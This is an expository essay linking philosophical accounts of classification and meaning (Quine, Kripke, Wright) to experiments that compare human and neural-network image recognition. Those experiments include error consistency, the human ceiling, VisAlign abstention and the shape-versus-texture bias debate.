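W. V. O. Quine (1969) answered Goodman by appealing to similarity. He wrote that we expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. In his account, green emeralds form a kind, and a word is projectible if it is true of all and only the members of a kind. Quine did not think this solved the puzzle, because he considered the general notion of similarity scientifically dubious, though basic to thought and language.

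He gave an evolutionary explanation for why it works anyway. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he described the sense of similarity as one of our "animal endowments" and presumably a product of natural selection, in so far as it leads to successful expectations. Creatures that sorted the world into useless groups would have tended to die early. This explanation fits the toy model of Ebtekar and colleagues, in which selection improves on an initial preference but cannot create one. It also gives a reason to trust human judgement about animals and fruit, but that reason does not obviously extend to X-ray scans, which our ancestors never had to sort.

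Quine also thought that science moves beyond our inherited sense of similarity. Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, quotes his remark that colour "is king in our innate quality space" but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Chemists can compare samples by their molecules, and biologists can compare organisms by common ancestors or genes. Quine expected each mature science to replace similarity with a precise relation, until it no longer needed the general notion. He accepted that the everyday sense could continue alongside the scientific ones, and Khalidi finds him undecided on whether it would last.

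Khalidi gives the example of "vertebrate", a word biologists first applied to animals with a spinal column. They later defined the group by descent, and it now includes some organisms that have no spinal column. A classifier that sorted by visible backbones would match the original human category but not the one biologists now use. Quine's account can therefore support both using human judgement as a starting point and overruling it.

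### What someone meant by a word

The correct label for a new photograph may be the one that fits what the labeller meant by writing "cat" under a thousand earlier ones. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, contains the best-known argument that settling the matter this way is harder than it looks.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

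*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit both functions. The sceptic grants that your arithmetic and memory are sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic challenges you to find some fact about you, of any kind, that made it true that you meant plus. The fact must also show why you *ought* to answer 125, not just that you will.

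Kripke considers about ten candidates. A remembered instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he did "plus". A more promising candidate is your disposition to give the sum when asked. Kripke objects that people have no such disposition for numbers too large for any brain to handle, that some of their dispositions are to make mistakes, and that dispositions describe what people do rather than what they should do. If someone regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, we want to say that she means plus and has made an error. But if her dispositions determined her meaning, she would mean some other function and her answer would be correct.

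The objection about size has less force for images, because a person could look at any one possible picture and give an answer, even though nobody could look at them all. Mistakes remain a serious problem. A labeller might reliably write "cat" under photographs of foxes at dusk, and if "cat" means whatever she is disposed to call a cat, those labels are correct.

Kripke also considers a machine built to add, and the same reasoning applies directly to a trained network. The network's weights determine its answer for every grid of pixels, but they don't determine which of those answers are malfunctions, because that depends on what the network was built to do.

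### The community answer and the label "cat"

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding to the sceptic that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "plus", but replying that we do not need such a fact. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours in enough cases, and we withdraw the claim if they become bizarre. The practice is useful because a customer who asks for five red apples needs a grocer who uses "five", "red" and "apple" as she does. On Kripke's account, it is a brute fact about how we live that people agree in this way.

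On this view, a new labeller or a classifier uses "cat" correctly to the extent that it agrees with competent speakers. A photograph of a tabby on a sofa has a right answer because nearly everyone would call it a cat. A picture reduced almost to static may have no right answer, because people would disagree about it or not know what to call it. The right answer also depends on who counts as a competent speaker. Most people can recognise a cat, but far fewer can recognise a Burmese cat, so the competent speakers for that label might be breeders.

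Kripke's account concerns when we may say that somebody means something. We should not take it to mean that "cat" simply means "what most people call a cat". If communal dispositions constituted meaning, the sceptic's objections to individual dispositions would apply to them too.

Wright (1984) argues that a community is ultimately no better than an individual as a source of objective meaning. Everyone's past uses of "plus" are still finite in number, and they fit both addition and a quus-like function that diverges from it at some number nobody has reached. Similarly, all the world's existing cat photographs and captions fit many different rules for labelling the next photograph.

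Whole communities also make mistakes. Suppose everyone who saw only one dark frame from a wildlife camera agreed on "fox", and the next frame showed that the animal was a cat. We would naturally say they were all wrong, but we couldn't if the right answer were simply whatever people agreed on about the first frame. A defender of this standard could also count what people would say after seeing the next frame. This helps, but it makes the standard depend less on how the original picture looks to people.

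Paul Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller raise a more abstract objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The community answer relies on a rule for when to say that Jones means plus, namely when he agrees with us often enough. If no fact determines which rule anyone is following, then no fact determines whether we are following this rule or a variant that changes next year. The community answer would then depend on facts about which rule we are following, after giving up on such facts.

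Kripke accepts that the idea of following a rule has no real content for a person considered in isolation, but other critics object to this consequence. Kloeg (2013), in *Community Rules*, calls it the most counterintuitive implication of the private language argument and proposes a conception of rule-following that avoids it. Philosophers had been arguing since 1954 about whether language requires a community, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*.

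George Wilson draws a different lesson from Kripke. He holds that facts about meaning exist but become settled only over time, as people keep using a word. The toy guns that puzzled the annotators working for Volkov and colleagues may be an example. It is plausible that earlier use of the word "gun" had not settled whether toy guns counted, and that the team decided the answer instead of discovering it.

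People can label photographs without resolving these disputes. But even someone who rejects Kripke's scepticism entirely has to say what makes a label correct on a new image, and the training labels alone do not determine that.

### Four possible sources of the standard

Philosophers have proposed several things that could do it, and a photograph of a lifelike toy cat shows how they come apart.

The right label might depend on divisions in nature that people discover. Khalidi, following John Stuart Mill, takes natural kinds to be groups that are useful for scientific explanation and prediction, and whose members share many important properties. The toy is then not a cat, whatever it looks like, because it has none of a cat's biology. Atomic number settles which element a sample is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that species are harder to separate because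 they evolve. It is also unclear what natural kind would correspond to ImageNet's "steel arch bridge".

The labeller's intention might determine the right answer. Whoever sets up the categories would decide which property "cat" stands for, and a label would be right if the object has that property. ImageNet's builders did something like this when they gave workers a written definition of each category. On this view, a toy cat is a cat if they meant to include toys. But they may never have thought about toys, and Kripke's sceptic would add that the words in a definition also need interpreting.

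Whether a classifier's answer is right can depend on what the answer is used for. Mill observed that a geologist groups fossils by period and a zoologist groups them by family, and neither is mistaken. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, attributes a similar view to Goodman, for whom kinds are relevant to one purpose or another. A biologist counting wild animals needs a classifier that keeps toy cats out of the "cat" category, while a shopkeeper searching a catalogue for cat-shaped presents needs one that includes them.

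**Human response.** The right label might be the one people would give when they look at the picture. If the toy fools them, "cat" is correct, and the manufacturer's records are irrelevant. This standard is definite only if someone specifies who looks, for how long, and what answers they may give. The designers of the silhouette experiment had to decide all three, and different choices might have produced different right answers.

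## Measuring agreement with human judgements

Measuring agreement with people requires a fixed procedure for collecting their answers and a formula that reduces two lists of answers to one number. Many of the procedures and formulas now in use come from experiments at the University of Tübingen.

### The standard experiment

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues described the standard experiment in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). A participant sees a picture for 200 milliseconds, then patterned noise for 200 milliseconds, and clicks on one of 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "clock". The categories are broad because people who see a German shepherd call it a dog. ImageNet's categories are narrower, so the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds of dog, did the same for the other 15 categories, and took the category with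 the highest total as the network's answer. Later experiments use the average instead of the sum, so that "dog" does not score higher just because it includes so many breeds.

The brief flash and the noise limit how far the brain can go back over a picture, which the networks could not do either. (Whether this makes the comparison fair is debatable.)

The team distorted the pictures in twelve ways, including blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast, and collected 82,880 human answers, from five or six people for most distortions. People and the three networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate under every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. As the distortions got stronger, the networks' answers also became skewed towards particular categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified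 almost every picture as a bottle, whereas people's answers stayed spread across the categories.

Networks trained on a distortion could beat people on it, but they did not do as well on other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of their training, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

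### Error consistency

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency to measure whether two observers fail on the same pictures. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic psychologists and doctors use to compare two raters, to a record of only whether each answer was right or wrong.

The calculation starts with observed agreement, the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If observer A is right with probability *p*(A), observer B is right with probability *p*(B), and their successes are independent, then both are right with probability *p*(A) × *p*(B) and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*(A)) × (1 − *p*(B)). Adding the two gives

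expected agreement = *p*(A) *p*(B) + (1 − *p*(A))(1 − *p*(B)).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose that A and B each get 80 of 100 pictures right.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Only A right | 16 | 10 |
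| Only B right | 16 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Agreement | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. It would be 1 if A and B failed on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance. If they never failed together, observed agreement would be 0.60 and kappa would be −0.25.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. In its model, B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share that B copies. In the example, B copies 37.5% of the results and agrees by chance on 68% of the others, for a total agreement of 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.68 = 0.80.

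The correction for chance makes a large difference when both observers are accurate. The trained annotator and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 92% of their 1,500 pictures, but given their error rates, chance alone would produce about 89%, so kappa is only about 0.30.

A difference in accuracy between two observers also limits their kappa. If observer A is right on 95% of the pictures and observer B on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35%. Expected agreement is 0.59 and observed agreement cannot exceed 0.65, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, however similar the two are in other respects. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, kappa is 0. Klein and colleagues point out that people in these experiments tend to be closer in accuracy to each other than to the networks, which by itself makes higher kappa values between people likely.

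### Sharing the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not take into account which wrong answers were given. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two hypothetical systems with almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes bears for books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand. The paper compares this to marking a multiple-choice quiz. Two students who both get a question wrong may have little in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they probably share a misunderstanding, or else the question is misleading.

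Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the pictures that both observers get wrong. It applies the kappa formula again, this time to the labels. Observed agreement is the share of these pictures on which both give the same wrong label, and expected agreement is calculated from how often each observer uses each label.

In the example above, A and B both failed on ten pictures. Suppose all ten show bears, each observer answers "cat" five times and "dog" five times, and their answers match on eight pictures. They would be expected to match on five by chance, so misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If B instead answered "book" all ten times, misclassification agreement would be 0. Error consistency is 0.375 in both cases.

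However, 90 of the 100 pictures no longer count, so the measure needs many shared failures to be reliable. A related measure by the same team compares how each observer's errors are distributed over the wrong labels for each true category. It does not require both observers to have seen the same pictures, so it can be used with old experiments for which only summary tables remain.

### The human ceiling

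A kappa of 0.3 between a network and a person is hard to interpret until we know how well people agree with each other. Researchers therefore calculate the same measure for pairs of people and use the average as a benchmark, called the human ceiling. One such ceiling is the 81.3% agreement between participants in Reznik's experiment on images designed to make models disagree.

A model could exceed the ceiling set by agreement between people if it were more typical than any individual. Suppose that people's results follow a common pattern, from which each person departs at random on 10% of the pictures. Two people will then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pictures, while a model that reproduced the common pattern perfectly would agree with each person on 90%.

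In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. They used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. Despite their different designs, these two networks made much the same mistakes, which matched people's mistakes only slightly more than chance would predict.

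In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, reported a much larger comparison of 52 models and 90 people on 17 collections of altered pictures, with 85,120 human answers. Different people had seen different pictures in the 2018 experiment, so their answers couldn't be compared picture by picture. The team therefore collected new answers from people who saw the same pictures. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the collections, and training on more pictures helped more than changing the models' design. But people still agreed with each other about which pictures were hard much more than any model agreed with them.

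The average combines two different results. On five collections (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), people were still more accurate than most models, and the models that came closest to them in accuracy also made the most human-like errors. On the other 12, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people overall. The size of its training set alone cannot explain this, because a network called Noisy Student, trained on a comparably large set, was more accurate than people but had one of the lower scores for error consistency.

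### More accurate than people, with different mistakes

The web pictures used to train models may already include some of the 2021 distortions, so LAION-C, the set of artificial distortions from Li and colleagues, is a stricter test. It applies six distortions at five strengths to 273 pictures in each of 16 categories. The mosaic distortion, for example, replaces each tile of the picture with another small photograph of matching colour. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers. They had 2.5 seconds to view each picture and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the conditions were more generous than those of the standard experiment.

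The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The last column is for a large network from the EVA family, which had the best overall score.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Digital glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
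| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

The model's lead comes from the last three distortions. The multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%, between the average and the best human results. ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

The sticker images show how a model can beat people without recognising objects the way they do. At the strongest setting, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classified these images from what remained of the background. The distorted images do contain usable information, since training a model on the distortions raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

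Error consistency (kappa) between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, though the main text of the study gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they might seem, partly because each picture had only one human answer, so the experiment could not measure how consistently people agree with each other. Also, the best model's accuracy was 67.5% and the average person's was 47.0%, which would limit kappa to about 0.60 even if their failures overlapped as much as possible. A kappa of 0.45 is much closer to that limit than to 1.

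### How noisy the measure is

The results of such experiments often appear as rankings of the most human-like models, but kappa depends heavily on a small number of shared failures. If A and B in the earlier example had shared eight failures instead of ten, with their accuracies unchanged, kappa would have been 0.25 instead of 0.375.

Klein and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew new samples of the same size from the recorded answers, with some answers appearing more than once and others not at all. They recalculated kappa for each sample and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with 400 pictures, the range was about 0.2 wide, which is about as large as the whole gap between people and machines in the 2021 experiments.

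They then applied the method to the 2021 data. People still agreed with each other more than with the models, and the researchers call the gap "probably real". But each of the 52 models had a range that overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Rankings from the resampled data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original, so the order was not arbitrary, but the data were not enough to tell which of two similar models was more human-like. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, a version of CLIP came first in error consistency, and any of the other nine models in the top ten could have been second. These ranges may be too narrow, because resampling answers does not fully capture the uncertainty from testing only four to six people per condition.

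Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer and choosing pictures on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. The large difference reported in 2020 was based on 1,280 pictures, which meets the 1,000-answer minimum, but many later comparisons between individual models fall below it.

### Difficulty on a human scale

Averaging over distortions is also a problem, because nobody can say how much blur equals a given amount of noise. Mixing mild and severe distortions can also inflate agreement. If two observers get every mildly distorted picture right and every severely distorted one wrong, kappa over the whole set is 1, even though this shows only that both find severe distortion hard.

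A model's performance is a poor guide to how hard a picture is for people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) used models' confidence and their agreement with each other as measures of difficulty, and found that human accuracy was only weakly related to either.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore measure difficulty by how far human accuracy falls. They first convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The difficulty score for a distortion at a given strength is then

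(mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures.

Suppose people are typically 95% accurate on undistorted pictures and 80% accurate on blurred ones. The logits of these accuracies are 2.94 and 1.39, and if the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −3.1. Any distortion with that score counts as equally difficult, whatever it looks like.

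Xu and colleagues calculated the score for 65 conditions from the 2021 experiments, with four participants in each. They used a statistical clustering method to sort the conditions into four groups, which they call regimes. They use "out-of-distribution" to describe a regime's difficulty for people, not its relation to any model's training images.

| Regime | Human accuracy | Agreement between people |
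|---|---|---|
| Reference | close to that on undistorted pictures | too few errors to say much |
| Near | moderately lower | people fail on many of the same pictures and often choose the same wrong label |
| Far | much lower | people still share failures, but less often the wrong label |
| Extreme | no better than guessing | little agreement of either type |

The researchers suggest that mild distortion makes certain pictures mislead many people in the same way, and that with stronger distortion the errors depend more on who is looking. They leave out the extreme regime when comparing models with people, because people's errors there have no common pattern for a model to match. The regime was also a better predictor of which categories people confused than the type of distortion was.

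The researchers compared three families of model. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, combine information from small neighbouring patches of a picture. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. The third family is vision-language models, such as CLIP. For each model, the researchers averaged two measures of agreement with people, error consistency and misclassification agreement. They then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people, so a score of 1, the human ceiling, means that a model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

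In the near regime, where distortion was mild, vision transformers were less human-like than vision-language models and convolutional networks, although they were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures. In the far regime, vision-language models and vision transformers were about level, and both were more human-like than convolutional networks. (One sentence in the study's introduction reverses the order of vision transformers and convolutional networks in the far regime, but the order given here matches the detailed results, discussion and abstract.) No model came close to the human ceiling.

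Comparing whole families is safer than ranking single models, but all these results depend on the same few participants. The human scale also does not correct for differences in the models' accuracy. Under strong blur and strong noise, the error consistency of convolutional networks was close to zero, perhaps partly because their accuracy had fallen well below that of people. The families also differ in their training data, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether design or training explains the differences.

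### When people would rather not answer

All of these experiments require an answer from one of 16 categories, even for a picture that looks like static. Outside the laboratory a person could say "I can't tell". Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VisAlign*, added this option. Their test has 900 pictures and ten categories, all familiar mammals such as tigers, zebras and humans, with abstention as an eleventh answer. The pictures fall into three groups:

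- On "must-act" pictures a classifier should name the animal. They include ordinary photographs, animals in unlikely places, and photographs with slight noise designed to mislead networks.
- On "must-abstain" pictures it should decline. They include trucks, donkeys, drawings of elephants, and invented creatures such as a zebra with an elephant's head.
- "Uncertain" pictures are cropped or damaged, at strengths from barely visible to overwhelming, and people waver between naming the animal and abstaining.

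For each uncertain picture, 134 people chose one of the ten mammals or an option that covered "none of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". The target is the whole spread of their answers. If 60% say "tiger" and 40% abstain, an ideal model would give those two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Lee and colleagues measure the difference by the Hellinger distance, which in its standard form is

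distance = √(½ × the sum of (√*p* − √*q*)² over all 11 answers),

where *p* is the share of people who gave an answer and *q* is the model's probability for it. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A model that gave "tiger" a probability of 0.9 and abstention 0.1 would be at a distance of about 0.26 from these people, and a model that was certain of "tiger" would be at about 0.47. Accuracy would count both models as simply right.

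The researchers tested five network designs with several ways of converting a network's uncertainty into abstention, such as measuring how evenly it spreads its probability over the ten mammals. No combination did well on every kind of picture. One vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, had an average distance of 0.06 on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on uncertain pictures, but 0.76 on the invented creatures, which it usually labelled as real animals. These networks are now old, but the test still covers a part of human behaviour that error consistency leaves out.

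VisAlign's human standard is partly a set of rules, because the researchers assigned the labels for two of the three groups of pictures themselves. The 134 annotators judged only the third group, the uncertain pictures. Plenty of people would call a drawing of an elephant an elephant, as ImageNet-Sketch would, but VisAlign requires abstention because it defines its categories by realistic photographs. The combined eleventh option also does not distinguish between being sure that a picture shows no tiger and being unable to see what it shows.

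A separate reliability score explicitly rewards models for matching human limits. If most people cannot recognise the animal in a damaged picture, a model earns one point for abstaining and none for naming it correctly.

### What a high score shows about how a model works

Geirhos and colleagues hold that two observers using the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors do not prove they share a strategy. They compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different procedures but always produce the same result, so one cannot tell from the output which of them a computer ran.

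The grass rule could score well in the same way. If cows on grass were photographed in fog of varying thickness, a person and the rule would both answer "cow" when the fog was thin, and both would fail when it was thick enough to hide the cow and the grass. Error consistency would be high even though the person recognised the cow and the rule detected only the grass. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the good results of convolutional networks under mild distortion. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture can often agree with people who rely on shape.

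Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that systems with similar errors also tended to have similar internal activity. The relation was stronger for misclassification agreement than for their comparison of errors by category. But measuring internal activity this way requires access to a network's calculations, and for people the researchers had only recorded answers. The relation may not hold between a network and a brain, because networks often share training data and basic design.

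A low score is stronger evidence of a difference if the observers are about equally accurate and the sample is large. Even then, it does not show what the difference is. The observers might use different cues, weigh the same cues differently, or favour different answers when unsure.

A model can also give good answers and still differ from people in ways that a more detailed test reveals. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares how models and people describe scenes, a broader task than classification. Multimodal language models made fewer errors of every type than earlier models, but they still sometimes based their descriptions on different parts of the picture than people did.

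Someone who only wants to predict a classifier's answers may not care how it reaches them. For that purpose, a high agreement score is useful evidence about similar pictures. It is weaker evidence about other kinds, because the convolutional networks that agreed fairly well with people under mild distortion showed almost no agreement with them under strong blur.

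## Shape, texture and the cues that people and classifiers use

Agreement scores do not show which cues a classifier used. A cue is a kind of visual information, such as shape, texture or colour, that a person or classifier can use to classify an image. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so to separate them researchers have to make pictures in which the two conflict or one is missing. The best-known experiment of this kind led to the claim that people recognise objects by shape and neural networks by texture.

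### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only the pictures that all four convolutional networks (CNNs) in their test classified correctly. They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another. One result was a cat with an elephant's wrinkled skin. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the original photograph. For the combined picture, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and its next two answers were a lemur and a black swan.

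The team made five such cue-conflict images for every pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so 1,200 contained a conflict. Ten people viewed the images under the standard experimental conditions. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

The score for this test is the shape bias:

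shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 of the pictures and assigns 30 to their shape category, 50 to their texture category and 20 to some other category. Its shape bias is 30 / 80, or 37.5%, because the measure leaves out the 20 other answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and answer by texture.

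The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that networks rely on texture because far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its boundary, and because a network's first steps detect local features. Texture is also enough for a good ImageNet score. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could not relate anything more than nine pixels apart, and it still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

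To see whether the design of the networks was responsible, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The nine-pixel network reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so its earlier preference for texture had come from the training images. (Whether a higher shape bias makes a classifier more accurate is a separate matter.)

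Much larger models later came close to the human score or passed it. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), turned image generators into classifiers by testing which category name best helped the generator restore a noisy copy of the picture. The classifier built from Google's Imagen scored 99%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human eyesight also raised shape bias to the human range. It puts the lower end of that range at 88%, the average for children aged four to six.

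### Objections to the pictures

By this score, the difference between people and the best models had almost disappeared. Critics have questioned what the score measures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to the experiment's design.

The texture pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used contain more than texture. Bottles, unlike elephants, have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. This fits their definition of a texture as any region with the same statistics throughout, but a network could answer "bottle" because it had detected small bottle shapes. Kriegeskorte's remark that texture is "shape at a fine scale" suggests that shape and texture can't be separated completely.

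Style transfer also spreads the texture across the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up local evidence across the picture will therefore find more evidence for the texture category. A control experiment in the original study supports this objection. When the researchers cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened, even though these pictures had lost all the contours inside the object. Geirhos and colleagues considered the control pictures much harder to interpret than the main ones.

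The last objection is that people answered by clicking on small silhouette icons of the categories, so someone who was unsure might have picked the icon that matched the outline in the picture. This could have raised the human score, but it cannot have affected the networks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise both cues. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. On the cue-conflict images, it was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people recognised the original texture pictures almost perfectly, so style transfer seems to have made many of the textures unrecognisable. Part of the 95.9% may therefore reflect people's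 inability to identify textures rather than a preference for shape. Some shapes were lost too, such as that of a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues also object to inferring what a classifier relies on from how it classifies images with conflicting cues. A cue may win because it is more conspicuous. A network could classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise an ordinary cat whose fur had been smoothed away. It helps to distinguish preference, which is the choice between conflicting cues, from reliance, which is the loss of accuracy when a cue is missing, and ability, which is accuracy when only that cue is present.

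Burgert and colleagues measured reliance. They chose 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. They then altered each photograph in four ways:

- They cut it into 9 square pieces and shuffled them, which disturbs the overall shape.
- They cut it into 36 pieces and shuffled them, which also breaks up local shapes such as a paw or a wheel.
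- They smoothed the surfaces with a filter that keeps strong edges, to reduce texture.
- They removed the colour.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from buttons labelled with the category names, in alphabetical order and without icons, or an extra button for "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

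| | 9 pieces | 36 pieces | Smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the surfaces were smooth, but only 28% when the photograph was cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. People kept 76%. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling does not change the texture inside it, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks of this type depend mainly on local shape.

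The same design kept 62% when trained with a newer method, and CLIP nearly matched people. Not all newer models behave this way, however, and EfficientNet's figure was 24%.

These figures are good evidence against a pure texture explanation, but weaker evidence of exactly how much networks rely on each cue. The smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture by the team's own measures, so keeping 80% of accuracy does not show that networks can do without texture. Shuffling also creates straight edges between unrelated pieces, which may confuse a network independently of the missing shapes. Some newer training methods blank out parts of the training pictures, which may prepare networks for shuffled ones. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge all three problems.

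Kayyam (2026) still defends the original claim in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes only once from the pixels to the answer, are fundamentally biased towards texture because of their design, and that more data will not change this. This is hard to reconcile with the results for ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and the share of accuracy it kept after shuffling rose from 28% to 62%, both without a change of design. Kayyam's argument may be stronger for a network's ability to use the overall shape of an object, which neither figure measures.

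Relying on texture is not necessarily a fault. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network on other kinds of pictures, it depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. The reliance on texture makes sense, since a field of wheat has a typical surface but no typical outline.

### Equal ratios and unequal abilities

Shape bias is a ratio, so a good classifier and a bad one can have the same score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as a model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

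Shape bias can also rise while a model gets worse. Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of the weights in several ResNets, from 32 bits per weight to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, but shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On separate tests of each cue, the networks had become worse at recognising both shape and texture.

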